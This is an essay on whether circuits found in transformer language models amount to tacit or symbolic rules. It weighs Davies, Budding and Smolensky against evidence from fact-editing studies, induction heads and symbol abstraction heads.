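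Schröder also disputed Davies's claim that causally systematic processes need inputs in a language of thought, an internal code structured like sentences. A syntactic property in Davies's sense could be as simple as one active unit, which is far simpler than a sentence. If Schröder is right, a circuit could be a tacit rule without meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for symbols with reusable parts.

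### Nearness in place of an identical pattern

Budding argues that large language models can have tacit knowledge. She accepts Davies's requirement that a system's inputs and outputs can be described in terms of their meaning, which is easy for a system that takes in and produces text. She also accepts that the system's causal common factors must match patterns in that meaning. But she thinks it is too strict to require that all inputs with a similar meaning share an identical property. In her version, the network's embedding layer only needs to place such inputs near one another in its vector space, because this guides them towards the same mechanism.

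Her example is a network that completes prompts about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". It is causally systematic if one common factor handles every prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another handles every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate. Another network might have memorised each prompt with its answer, like Evans's list speaker. Intervening on the two networks would distinguish them in the same way.

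For single tokens, the weaker requirement may not be necessary. A transformer starts with the same embedding for *coffee* wherever the word occurs, although some models add a vector for its position. Attention then adds context by moving information between positions. Davies's original requirement is therefore easier to meet for a rule about repeated tokens than for a rule about what sentences mean.

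Paraphrases are harder. "The Eiffel Tower" and "the tallest structure in Paris" share few tokens, so a mechanism that treats them alike has to rely on their vectors being close, and it is doubtful that this is enough. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so their vectors are probably fairly close too, yet the network has to give different answers for them. The mechanism must respond to the similarities between the paraphrases but not to those between the two landmarks. Measuring distances between vectors cannot show whether it does, so one has to intervene on the mechanism to find out.

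Budding also discusses another distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge, on which a rule is explicit if someone could in principle describe it from the network's internals, and tacit only if the structure that guides the behaviour cannot be described this way. Every circuit that researchers have successfully analysed would then contain an explicit rule. But Rumelhart and McClelland denied something else, that the mechanism uses a statement of the rule, and a mechanism can be described correctly without containing such a statement.

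### What editing a fact shows

Budding's main evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau and colleagues. They first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They corrupted a model's activations so that it no longer completed a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" correctly, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. MLP layers in the middle of the network were important.

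Meng and colleagues suggested that these layers work as a memory of keys and values. The key is a vector that represents the subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value is a vector that carries facts about it, such as its location. They tested this with rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes a weight matrix so that a chosen key retrieves a new value. For example, they could edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

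*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes the edit as a rank-one update to the matrix that produces the MLP layer's output. "Rank-one" means that the edit can push the output in only one direction, d, by an amount that depends on the key:

new output for key k = old output for key k + (u · k) × d

Here u · k is the sum of the products of the matching entries of u and k. ROME makes u · k equal to 1 for the subject of the edit. Since d is the desired output minus the old one, adding d gives the desired output. If u · k is 0.9 for another key, the output for that key changes by 90 percent of d, and if u · k is 0, the output stays the same.

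Meng and colleagues tested whether an edit carried over to paraphrases (generalization) and whether it left unrelated prompts alone (specificity). Both scores were high, though below 100 percent. One model, edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, even produced text saying that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding thinks these results are roughly what one would expect from a causal common factor, since one change affects the prompts about a single fact and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. She calls the evidence compelling but preliminary.

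This argument has a gap. Changing a common factor will change every case, but so can other changes. Suppose someone gave Evans's list speaker a new reflex that replaced John with Harry whenever the name a came up. All ten sentences would change together, although the speaker still had 100 separate states. An edit can install a mechanism of this kind. By the formula above, any prompt with a similar key receives a similar push, whatever the model previously did with that prompt. The success with paraphrases shows that the model represents them similarly at that layer, but not that its original answers came from there.

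Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better at the layers where causal tracing locates the fact. The choice of layer affected success, but once they had accounted for it, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation. They had expected that knowing where a model stores a fact would help in changing it, and they wrote that their results "appear to fully disconfirm this hypothesis". Budding discusses this study and concludes that causal tracing may not reliably find the causal common factors. She adds that a common factor might extend over several layers, since networks often do similar work in more than one.

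Newer research makes the gap look wider. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) examined edits made with ROME and with MEMIT, a related method that spreads the change over several layers. A single mask that blocks selected values in the network reversed edits of quite different facts. Applying the mask before the edit reduced the success rate from 98 percent to 38 percent. The paper concludes that the edits add a strong signal rather than overwrite the old fact. Later layers attend disproportionately to this signal, which stops the old fact from reaching the output. If so, making such an edit is very like giving the list speaker a new reflex.

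*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) supports part of this picture. It compared how much each layer contributed to the old and new answers before and after successful edits made with ROME, MEMIT and two other methods. Attention layers in the middle and later parts of the network provided most of the support for the new answer, while attention and MLP layers in the middle together suppressed the old one. The edited MLP layer is thus only one part of what changes the output.

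The edits also leave much of the model's related behaviour unchanged. According to *ALOE* (2026), current methods disturb other facts about the same subject and fail to reach facts that the new one implies. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may not place it in Italy. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews tests beyond the traditional ones and reports that success on the edited prompt can decline when people ask natural questions, when the model answers freely, or after a series of edits.

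If an edit doesn't change implied facts, that doesn't by itself refute Budding. The country where a tower stands might be a separate fact with its own common factor, in which case the original rule covered fewer cases than expected. Failures on natural questions about the edited fact itself are more damaging, because those questions clearly fall under the same rule. Together with the evidence that the old fact survives, these failures suggest that the edits often miss whatever produced the original answers.

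Budding's philosophical point is stronger than her example. An intervention can show that a network is causally systematic, and the later studies don't rule out that language models are. But tacit knowledge concerns the mechanism a model already had, and the editing experiments mostly show what the model does after researchers have added something to it.

### What the view asks of a circuit

Ablation and activation patching suit this purpose better than editing, because they remove or exchange what training put into the network. But a behaviour can survive the ablation of a component that normally helps produce it, because backup heads like those in GPT-2 small can take over. The causal common factor might then be a group of heads that normally work together, along with their backups.

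Allowing groups makes the test easier to pass, and allowing groups of any size makes it worthless. The whole network takes part in every answer it gives, so it would count as the common factor for every rule its behaviour fits. Specificity therefore matters as much as generalization. Removing the state for "a" from Evans's articulated speaker is informative because it leaves 90 sentences intact. A proposed circuit should likewise be much smaller than the network, and removing it should leave intact the behaviour that the rule does not cover.

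The cases should also differ in ways the rule ignores. Budding's landmark example is rather easy in this respect, because all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower concern one fact. By Marcus's definition, that fact isn't a rule, since it has no variable for other items to fill. A circuit for copying or addition has to handle items that may have little in common, including combinations that never occurred in training. If one set of components handles common names and another handles rare ones, the network's behavior may fit a single rule while its causal structure mirrors two.

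Whether a circuit is a tacit rule therefore depends on whether a single component, or a limited group of them, handles every case the rule covers and has little effect on other behaviour.

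## The view that rules only approximate what a network does

Davies concluded that connectionist networks follow tacit rules only approximately, and he saw this as a difficulty for connectionism. Paul Smolensky, whose account of networks Davies had relied on, thought it was what connectionists should expect. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, compared rules to Newton's mechanics in a world that obeys quantum mechanics. Newton's laws describe large, slow objects very well, and quantum theory explains why, but the world doesn't strictly obey them. If networks are like this, a circuit's algorithm could be a good summary of what part of a transformer does without being a rule the transformer follows.

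### Two processors and two levels

A beginner in physics solves a problem by recalling a law and applying it step by step. Smolensky attributed this to a conscious rule interpreter, which follows instructions stated in the concepts people use to talk about the task. Such rules suit science and law because many people can share them, check one another's results and start with little experience. An expert often sees the answer without going through the steps, which Smolensky attributed to an intuitive processor. He thought this processor also handled perception, practised movement and fluent speech.

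Cognitive scientists had traditionally assumed that the intuitive processor works like the conscious one, but unconsciously. Smolensky called this the unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis. It holds that experts and native speakers follow rules in sequence, and that the symbols in those rules stand for much the same concepts that people use consciously. He rejected it, as Rumelhart and McClelland had rejected the similar explicit inaccessible rule view, but he didn't claim to have refuted it. He objected that AI systems built on it were brittle, that nobody had managed to write common sense down as rules, and that researchers had learned almost nothing about the brain from it. He called the search for an alternative a hunch, and thought a serious test was at least a decade away.

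His alternative has three parts. First, the state of the intuitive processor is a list of numbers, one for each unit, which change according to an equation containing the connection weights. Second, a concept such as *coffee* corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The third part, which he numbered (8c), matters most for circuits. It is the claim that a complete, formal and precise description of the intuitive processor is generally tractable only at the level of the units, which he called the subconceptual level. Descriptions in the concepts people consciously use for a task belong to the conceptual level. For example, the past-tense network turns *go* into *went* at the conceptual level, while at the subconceptual level it passes activity between units for features such as a rounded sound preceded by a frontal sound and followed by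 a back sound.

Conceptual descriptions of intuitive processes will therefore be incomplete, informal or imprecise. The past-tense network offers an example of each. A rule for regular verbs is incomplete because it doesn't cover *wept*. The remark that similar-sounding verbs tend to get similar endings is informal. "Add the regular ending to a regular verb" is imprecise because the network gave *membled* as the past tense of *mail*. Smolensky allowed that a perfect conceptual description might exist in principle, but claimed it would be too unwieldy for building models or making predictions.

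### How soft constraints come to look like hard rules

When P holds, a rule of the form "if P, then Q" yields Q regardless of what other rules are in force. A positive connection from one unit to another is only a soft constraint, because it pushes the second unit towards being on when the first is on, but other connections can outweigh it. Only the whole set of connections has definite consequences, and adding a connection can cancel a conclusion that the network would have reached without it.

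Smolensky's main example of how such a system can seem to obey laws is a network that he and Riley described in 1984. It answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Some of its units represent whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Other units each represent a combination of changes that physics allows. By Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, so if current and resistance both rise, voltage must rise too. If current rises and resistance falls, voltage can rise, fall or stay the same. Of the 27 possible combinations of changes in the three quantities, 13 are lawful. The network's knowledge of Ohm's law is spread over the units for lawful combinations, and no unit represents the law itself.

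A question fixes the values of some units, and the rest then change hundreds of times before the network settles. The changes are partly random. In networks of this type, the probability that a unit turns on is typically

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

where x is the unit's total weighted input and T is a number called the computational temperature. With an input of 4, the unit turns on 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 4, and 98 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.25, it fails to turn on only about once in nine million times. The temperature falls as the network runs, so a mild preference gradually becomes a near certainty.

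The network searches for the state with the highest harmony, a number that measures how well a state satisfies all the constraints together. If the problem is well posed, exactly one state that fits the question has the highest harmony, and that state obeys all the laws of the electrical circuit. The network provably reaches this state if given unlimited time. It settles the parts of its answer in roughly the order a rule-based program would infer them. Smolensky wrote that it is "as though the model had those laws written down inside it".

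The resemblance ends when conditions are less than ideal. If the question contains contradictory information, the network satisfies as many constraints as it can, even if that means breaking Ohm's law. If there is too little information, it settles on one of the possible answers. With less time, it makes more mistakes. Smolensky described this using the linguists' distinction between competence, an idealised ability, and performance, what the system actually does. Hard rules describe the network's competence, but explaining its performance requires the soft constraints.

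This example proves that soft constraints can produce lawful answers, but its designers built in the lawful combinations, so it is weak evidence about what training produces. The network also stores Ohm's law case by case. In this respect it is closer to Evans's list speaker than to his articulated one, and Marcus would probably have called it a table. A trained circuit that applied one operation to every case would be harder for Smolensky to explain in this way.

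### What would refute the view

Smolensky said he would be proved wrong if connectionist models turned out merely to implement, on unusual hardware, symbolic programs that account exactly and completely for behaviour at the conceptual level. He wrote that this would be "a genuine defeat" for the research programme he believed many connectionists were pursuing.

Replying to commentators in the same issue of the journal, Smolensky explained what he meant by implementation. A computer that implements the programming language Lisp does exactly what a Lisp program specifies. Quantum mechanics does not implement Newton's mechanics in this sense, because Newton's laws follow from it only in a limit, roughly as masses grow very large and speeds very small. He called this looser relation refinement. For networks, the limits include unlimited time, unlimited units, and no overlap between the patterns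 stored in memory. He called his position limitivist, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same word for its conclusion.

His hypotheses concerned the human mind, and (8c) contains the word "generally", so no single circuit in a transformer could refute them. But they suggest two questions to ask about a circuit. The first is whether its algorithm is complete or other components also affect the answers. Researchers have measured this for several circuits. The second is whether the algorithm is precise, or whether the components carry out its steps only roughly, with results that depend on numerical details the algorithm leaves out.

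It also matters whose concepts the algorithm uses. The algorithm for indirect objects refers to names and repetitions, which any reader of the sentence would recognise, but the one for modular addition refers to sines and cosines, which hardly anyone thinks of when working out that three hours after eleven o'clock is two o'clock. Even an exact description in terms of sines and cosines would not be the defeat Smolensky described, which requires an exact account in the concepts of the task.

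This criterion is weaker than it looks. In a commentary printed with Smolensky's article, the philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine pointed out that symbolic theories had always used elements nobody is conscious of, such as the sound features of phonology. They thought symbolic theories really differed in using operations that respond to the structure of a representation. A circuit could therefore be symbolic even if its concepts are unfamiliar, which would be the intermediate position that Pinker and Prince allowed for.

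### Idealisation or elimination

Rules that only approximate a network's behaviour might still tell us something about how it works. Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, contrasts two ways a theory of competence could relate to a network. In the first, which he calls Newtonian and attributes to Smolensky, the theory describes an idealised subset of the network's behaviour, but the network doesn't produce that behaviour by knowing the theory, even tacitly. In the second, which he calls a rogue account, there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them embodies the theory.

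Suppose a transformer answers 95 percent of a task's questions correctly. On the Newtonian account, one soft process produces both the right answers and the wrong ones. On the rogue account, a circuit might follow the rule exactly while other components also contribute to the logits and sometimes outweigh it. The answers could be the same in both cases, but the network would contain the rule only in the second. Ablating the other components could help decide between the accounts. If the circuit is exact, the errors should largely disappear, provided that the ablation doesn't disturb the circuit's inputs.

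Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, another of the commentaries, drew a more radical conclusion from (8c), which he took to mean that the true laws of cognition exist only at the subconceptual level. If so, he argued, symbolic theories are false and the symbols they posit do not exist. He compared these symbols to caloric, a fluid that scientists once believed caused heat. The caloric theory yielded good predictions for many years, but the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, yielded better ones, and scientists concluded that caloric did not exist.

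Stich knew that a false theory can be about real things, as Ptolemy's theory of the planets was. There is no agreed test for telling such theories from those about things that don't exist, so Stich asked whether a network contains anything we could identify with a symbol. A symbolic program can reverse a belief by adding "not" to a stored expression. Retraining a network to answer no instead of yes changes weights throughout the network, and Stich expected that no stable group of units would represent the proposition both before and after.

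Smolensky replied that caloric had been abandoned, but thermodynamics, the large-scale theory of heat, had survived, and molecular theory had explained why it works. This defends symbolic laws better than it defends symbols, since caloric turned out not to exist. Stich's premise is also easier to test now. Soulos and colleagues exchanged "twice" for "thrice" in a network that contained something much like an independently movable symbol, so Stich's conclusion seems wrong for at least that network.

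Antony and Levine confronted Smolensky with a dilemma. If symbolic structure helps explain what a network does, the network implements a symbolic process. If it doesn't, the symbolic theory gets the inputs and outputs right, but its explanation of them is "fantasy". Smolensky responded by proposing approximate constituents. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves features such as hot liquid and a burnt smell, but also brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting with a can of coffee would leave different features. The overlap between these remainders causes the network to treat coffee similarly in different contexts.

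This seems to be a third possibility, because the remainder has causal effects without being the same symbol each time. Researchers can test for it in a transformer by moving such a remainder from one context to another. An exact symbol should work equally well in both contexts, while an approximate constituent should work less well the more the contexts differ.

### Recent versions

When some commentators proposed David Marr's levels of analysis as a framework for the debate, Smolensky objected that the levels suit machines that compute exactly, such as adding machines. He said they would have to allow for algorithms that only approximate the computation. Griffiths and colleagues use the levels this way, with symbols describing the problem and networks approximating the solution. They think the symbolic system still helps explain the network's behaviour, because training led the network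 to approximate that system. They compare this to bird flight, where aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, and feathers and muscles explain how.

Their evidence from circuits is mixed. They say that induction heads copy largely regardless of content, that the parts of circuits are often modular, and that the same circuits turn up in different tasks. But they also call many circuits brittle, and report that the one for indirect objects breaks when the syntax changes slightly. An approximation can fail this way, but so can a hard rule with conditions that are too narrow. Smolensky expected soft systems to get worse gradually and criticized symbolic AI for being brittle, so a circuit that fails abruptly is poor evidence for his view in particular.

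*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* suggests that people and networks learn to use external symbol systems, such as written equations, and with practice internalise approximations of them. In Smolensky's similar account of skill, a learner follows a memorised rule until experience has built connections that do the task directly. The essay adds that when people learn something new, even adults' answers may match the systematic generalisation only 70 to 90 percent of the time.

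Another possibility is that networks are close to symbolic for some tasks and not for others. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, starts from the S-shaped curve in the formula above, which many networks use to convert a unit's input into its output. When the input is near zero, the output changes smoothly with it, but when the input is far from zero, the output stays close to 0 or 1. The same network can therefore respond gradually in one place and almost like a switch in another.

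Boleda calls processing near-discrete when a small part of a network is causally involved in handling a single piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. In one translation model, changing one neuron's value for the word "supported" switched the French verb from the past tense to the present. Boleda also cites the indirect-object circuit. She acknowledges that her definition is fuzzy and that about 90 percent of the attention heads in GPT-2 small respond to several different things. A mechanism can also meet this definition without being a rule. The neuron that switches the tense could be a feature of the kind connectionists always accepted, with no variable for different items to fill.

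Boleda hypothesized that language models encode grammar more symbolically and word meanings in a more distributed way, but a year later she was much less confident. In a seminar talk, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, Boleda (2026) worried that researchers usually pick a grammatical category and then look for it in a model, which can't show how common near-symbolic processing is. With Macocco and others, she had instead examined the positions in a model's final layer that take extreme values for most inputs. In several models, these positions constantly push the output towards frequent words such as "the", and the remaining positions together counteract that push when a rarer word is needed. Boleda counts this as a near-symbolic mechanism, though for frequency rather than grammar. The way the other positions jointly override the push also looks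 very like Smolensky's soft constraints.

In unfinished work, Boleda's group traced how much of a model is involved in each prediction and found little sign of near-symbolic processing. The amount of the network used for each token correlated moderately across models, at 0.48 on average. If the hypothesis were right, grammatical predictions should use less of the network, but Boleda reported that this was "not looking great". She called the general conclusion very tentative. Her group's review of 337 articles on syntax in transformers also found that 69 percent covered only English and that 30 percent of the results concerned one older model, BERT. The evidence so far suggests that near-symbolic processing is not widespread in language models, though a few circuits could still be rules.

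### Whether the view can absorb any result

No trained network matches an algorithm perfectly, so a defender of Smolensky can always call the algorithm an approximation. This makes the view seem too easy to defend. A pocket calculator gives wrong answers when its battery is failing, but nobody concludes that it only approximates its program. Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton similarly wrote in their commentary on Smolensky that a brain might really contain a symbolic system even if its performance falls short of the system's ideal specification.

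Robert Van Gulick complained that Smolensky had not explained what "exact", "complete" and "precise" mean, and doubted that any formal description of the intuitive processor would be exact at any level. That doubt applies less to a transformer, because its weights and equations describe its computation exactly, apart from rounding. But for GPT-2 small that description contains more than a hundred million numbers. Van Gulick thought it more important to ask which level has generalisations that help us understand the system. By that standard, a circuit's short algorithm could well be better than the weights.

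Smolensky's best answer is that a rule explains behaviour only if the lower-level theory implies that the rule holds to a certain degree in certain circumstances. He illustrated this with the commentator David Touretzky's example of a thermostat whose switch bounces when the temperature crosses the chosen setting. The rule is that the heating is on below the setting and off above it. Equations for the switch should show how long the rule fails after each crossing, and that it fails altogether if the temperature swings back and forth fast enough.

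Someone who says that a circuit only approximates a rule should be able to predict from the weights where the rule will fail. If soft constraints cause the errors, the errors should become gradually more common as other influences on the answer get stronger. A fault in an otherwise exact mechanism need not produce this pattern. Without such a prediction, calling the rule an approximation adds nothing to the observation that the circuit makes mistakes.

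The view would be hard to defend if a trained network met two conditions. An algorithm stated in the task's concepts would have to predict the network's answers throughout the task, even when other cues conflicted with the rule, and moderate changes to the circuit's activations would have to leave those answers unchanged. Smolensky's own compiled transformers come close to this by design, so the remaining question is whether training ever produces such a circuit.

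## Whether an induction head applies the same operation to any token

An induction head is the simplest circuit in a transformer that might contain a variable. When a text contains *lamp seven* and later reaches *lamp* again, the head raises the logit of *seven*. Written as a rule, this is "if the current token is x, and y followed an earlier x, predict y." Marcus would count the rule as algebraic only if the head does the same thing for every x and y. One can learn much about whether it does from the head's matrices, and more from experiments with arbitrary tokens.

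### How two heads copy a token

A single attention head in the first layer can't follow this rule. It can match the current *lamp* with the earlier *lamp*, since both positions start with the same embedding, but it would then copy *lamp*. The right answer, *seven*, is at the next position, where the vector starts as the embedding of *seven* and contains no information about the *lamp* before it. Elhage and colleagues describe transformers with one attention layer and no MLP layers as a store of learned patterns. These include pairs, such as *Barack* followed by *Obama*, and triples, in which an earlier token A and the current token B make a token C more likely.

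With two attention layers, two heads can do this together. A previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and adds a transformed copy of that token to the residual stream. The position of *seven* then also contains information about *lamp*. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its query from the current token and its keys from this previous-token information. It therefore attends to the position whose previous token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. Elhage and colleagues worked this out in small models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for such heads in larger models in *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

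The four learned matrices of an attention head always act in two pairs, so each pair can be multiplied into a single matrix:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V

W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the queries, keys and values, and W_O writes the result to the residual stream. If x is the vector at the current position and z the vector at an earlier one, the head's score for the earlier position is xᵀ W_QK z, leaving out a constant, where W_QK is the query-key matrix. If the head attends only to that position, it adds W_OV z to the residual stream, where W_OV is the output-value matrix.

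Now let e(t) be the embedding of token t, and P the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. Where *seven* follows *lamp*, the residual stream contains roughly e(seven) + P e(lamp). When *lamp* comes up again, the induction head's score for that position is

e(lamp)ᵀ W_QK e(seven) + e(lamp)ᵀ W_QK P e(lamp)

The first term compares *lamp* with *seven* and should be small. The second compares *lamp* with the mark and is large if the product W_QK P matches each token with itself. This is called K-composition because one head's output enters a later head's keys. The output can also enter the later head's queries or values, but Elhage and colleagues found almost only K-composition in their two-layer model.

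Suppose the text is *oak lamp seven fog lamp*, and a match scores 8 while everything else scores 0:

| Position | Token | Mark | Score from the last *lamp* | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | oak | oak | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | lamp | oak | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | seven | lamp | 8 | 0.9987 |
| 4 | fog | seven | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | lamp | fog | 0 | 0.0003 |

The first position is marked with its own token because it has nothing earlier to attend to. The head takes nearly all its information from position 3. Its output-value matrix turns e(seven) into a vector that raises the logit of *seven* when the network's last matrix converts the vector into logits. If *lamp* is replaced with *quartz* and *seven* with *the*, the marks and embeddings change, but the matrices stay the same and the head predicts *the*.

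### What random tokens rule out

Ordinary text is a poor test of this account. A model that predicts *Obama* after the second *Barack* may have copied it from earlier in the text or may have learned the name in training. Elhage et al. and Olsson et al. therefore used random token sequences that appear twice. Yang et al. describe a typical version, in which a block of 50 random tokens repeats. The prefix-matching score is the average attention from each repeated token to the position just after its earlier occurrence. A head that put all its attention there would score 1.

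Memorised word pairs can't explain success on this test. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which can form about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and most of these will never have occurred in its training text. More decisively, *lamp* can precede *seven* in one random sequence and *fog* in another. A fixed table that lists one next token for *lamp* must be wrong for at least one of these sequences, so the model has to use the sequence it is given.

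If the block always has the same length, a head can get a perfect score on the test without comparing any tokens. With a block of 50 tokens, for example, it could always attend 49 positions back. Researchers can rule this out by varying the length, or by checking the weights for K-composition, as Elhage and colleagues did.

A high average also does not show that the head works for every token. Yang and colleagues averaged over four sequences, or about 200 tokens from a vocabulary of over 100,000. If the head failed on one token in a hundred, the score would hardly change.

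### One operation, applied through learned vectors

The best reason to call this an algebraic rule is that the head uses the same weights for every token, whether *lamp* or *quartz*. In GPT-2 small, a head's query and key matrices together contain 98,304 numbers, far too few to store an independent entry for each of the 2.5 billion pairs of tokens. Because the weights are shared, the head avoids the trouble Marcus's networks had with unfamiliar digits, as long as the token has a suitable embedding, which the model can learn from quite different texts.

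The circuit also partly meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for reusable parts. At position 3, the residual stream contains *seven* as the token and *lamp* as the mark. Elhage and colleagues note that a layer can keep different information in different subspaces, roughly separate sets of directions within the same vector, and that the information stays there until another layer removes it. So the same *lamp* can appear either as a token or as a mark, and later heads can read one without the other. This structure is very modest, since a mark doesn't contain further marks.

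The objection is that an algebraic rule checks whether two tokens are identical, whereas the head measures how similar their vectors are. A head often works with only 64 dimensions, too few for 50,000 vectors to all be at right angles to one another. If their directions were random, two vectors would typically overlap by about an eighth of a perfect match, and the closest other token to any given token would overlap by about half. In the example above, that other token would score 4 instead of 8. Because softmax takes exponentials, it would get only about 2 percent of the attention, so the head would act almost as if it were checking for identical tokens. But real embeddings aren't random. *lamp* and *Lamp* probably have similar vectors, and a head may treat them as a partial match, which a rule about identical tokens would not do.

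A head can also copy some tokens better than others. Elhage and colleagues judged whether a head copies by the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps each attended token to the head's effect on the logits. These eigenvalues add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal, which contains each token's effect on its own logit. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee that tokens raise their own logits on average, but some tokens may still lower theirs. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 2) and (−2, −1) has two eigenvalues of 1, but its second diagonal entry is −1, so the second token lowers its own logit.

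Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found tokens that OpenAI's models of the time could not repeat on request, and suggested that these tokens had hardly occurred in training. Such a token resembles Marcus's unit that is always off, because training has had little chance to give the token a useful vector. Repeating a word on request involves more than an induction head, so the failure may have arisen in another part of the model. Experimenters tend to avoid such tokens, so the usual tests provide little evidence about how induction heads handle them.

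In a different kind of failure, the head works but the model still gives another answer. Elhage and colleagues show that a token's embedding also has a direct path to the logits, which bypasses every head and mostly reflects which tokens commonly follow which. If a story introduces a man called Barack Smith, the induction head raises the logit for *Smith* after the next *Barack*, while the direct path raises the logit for *Obama*. This fits Clark's rogue account, on which one part of a system embodies the rule and other parts can outweigh it. Imperfect matching between vectors is closer to what Smolensky had in mind, because in that case the rule's own mechanism is inexact.

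An induction head therefore applies the same operation to whichever ordinary tokens fill the two places, unlike a table of pairs. It falls short of Marcus's standard on rare tokens, where the operation is the same but the tokens' vectors may be poor.

### Whether induction heads carry the behaviour

A head can pass the random-token test and still have little effect on what the model does elsewhere. Researchers have credited induction heads with much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) cites a study by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing a small share of the strongest induction heads cut the benefit of examples by up to about 32 percent on abstract pattern tasks.

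Sabry and Belz tried to produce more of these heads. They trained language models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and trained others with the same amount of computation on text that also contained short copying exercises. Each exercise was a span of 20 random tokens followed by the same span, in either the original or reverse order. The exercises were frequent at first and tapered to none by the end of training. Sabry and Belz left the lowest and highest 5 percent of token numbers out of the exercises to avoid special and rare tokens.

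The exercises reliably increased induction-head activity but did not reliably improve in-context learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best billion-parameter model trained with exercises averaged 24.3, and the one trained only on ordinary text averaged 24.2. Scores this low make it hard to detect a benefit from any mechanism. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary text did best.

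Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer. This harmed in-context learning more than ablating random heads did, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on ordinary text. The extra induction activity in the other models seems to have been partly redundant and spread over more heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that producing a mechanism is different from making it "load-bearing", or necessary for the behaviour.

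Davies's test for whether a circuit is a tacit rule depends on what produces the behaviour, and a high prefix-matching score shows only that a head attends to the right places on one artificial task. The redundant heads may still contain a rule. Sabry and Belz measured how much the heads help with tasks such as answering questions, and a head could copy repeated tokens well while contributing little to those tasks. Their result does count against inferring that a model learns from examples by induction just because it has induction heads.

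A head that had learned from the reversed spans would predict the token before the earlier occurrence of the current one. More surprisingly, such heads barely appeared at any model size, even in the models trained on reversed spans. As an algebraic rule, "predict what came before x" is no more complicated than "predict what came after x", so how readily a transformer learns a rule depends on more than how simple the rule is to state.

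### Longer matches and whole words

A basic induction head matches a single token, which often isn't enough. If a text contains *red lamp seven* and *blue lamp fog*, both *seven* and *fog* have followed *lamp*. After another *red lamp*, a person would probably predict *seven*, but matching only *lamp* gives no reason to prefer *seven* to *fog*. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, trained networks on sequences from randomly generated artificial languages and found attention heads that match several preceding tokens, which they called n-gram heads (an n-gram is a run of n tokens). The rule for two tokens has three places to fill: if the last two tokens are x and y, and z followed an earlier x y, predict z.

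*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a further extension. In its sequences, the same token had different successors depending on which of several hidden contexts applied. Other attention heads identified the context, and the induction heads then learned from the prompt which earlier positions to attend to. It is unclear whether this circuit can handle abstract relations between tokens that have never occurred together.

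Token-level induction heads copy tokens exactly. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) also found concept induction heads, which copy whole words, including words made up of several tokens. When they ablated the token-level heads, models began to paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Copying nonsense tokens depended on the token-level heads, while the concept heads were important for tasks such as translating a word. The concept heads' output also seemed to represent a word's meaning independently of its language.

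Copying a meaningful passage fits a single rule, but either of two mechanisms can produce it. Only the token-level mechanism can copy nonsense, so the token-level heads are the only candidate for a common cause of all copying. Yet ablating them damages the copying of meaningful text much less than the copying of nonsense. The model is better described as having two rules, one whose variables stand for tokens and one whose variables stand for word meanings.

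### Rules about roles

The patterns ABA and ABB need a more abstract variable. Yang and colleagues gave language models prompts containing two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made of random tokens. One prompt is *iac ilege iac*, then *ptest yi ptest*, then *ks ixe*, with a separator after each of the first two tokens in every example. The right answer is *ks*. Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 got 95 percent of such problems right.

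An ordinary induction head can't solve this, because the current token is a separator and the tokens that followed earlier separators (*ilege*, *iac*, *yi*, *ptest* and *ixe*) are all wrong. The relation between the first token and the third is what stays the same across examples. Yang and colleagues propose that the model uses three kinds of attention head in turn.

*Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the third token of each complete example with the two before it and attend to the one it repeats. Their values encode whether the repeated token was first or second, but little about which token it is, so the result is a vector that stands for A or B.

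*Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third position of the earlier examples, pick up the role there (A or B), and predict that the same role comes next.

*Retrieval heads*, in later layers, use the predicted role to find the token with that role in the unfinished example. If the role is A, they attend to *ks* and copy it.

The role works like a pointer in a computer program, which gives an item's location instead of the item itself. Yang and colleagues call this "indirection" and consider it a basic feature of symbol processing.

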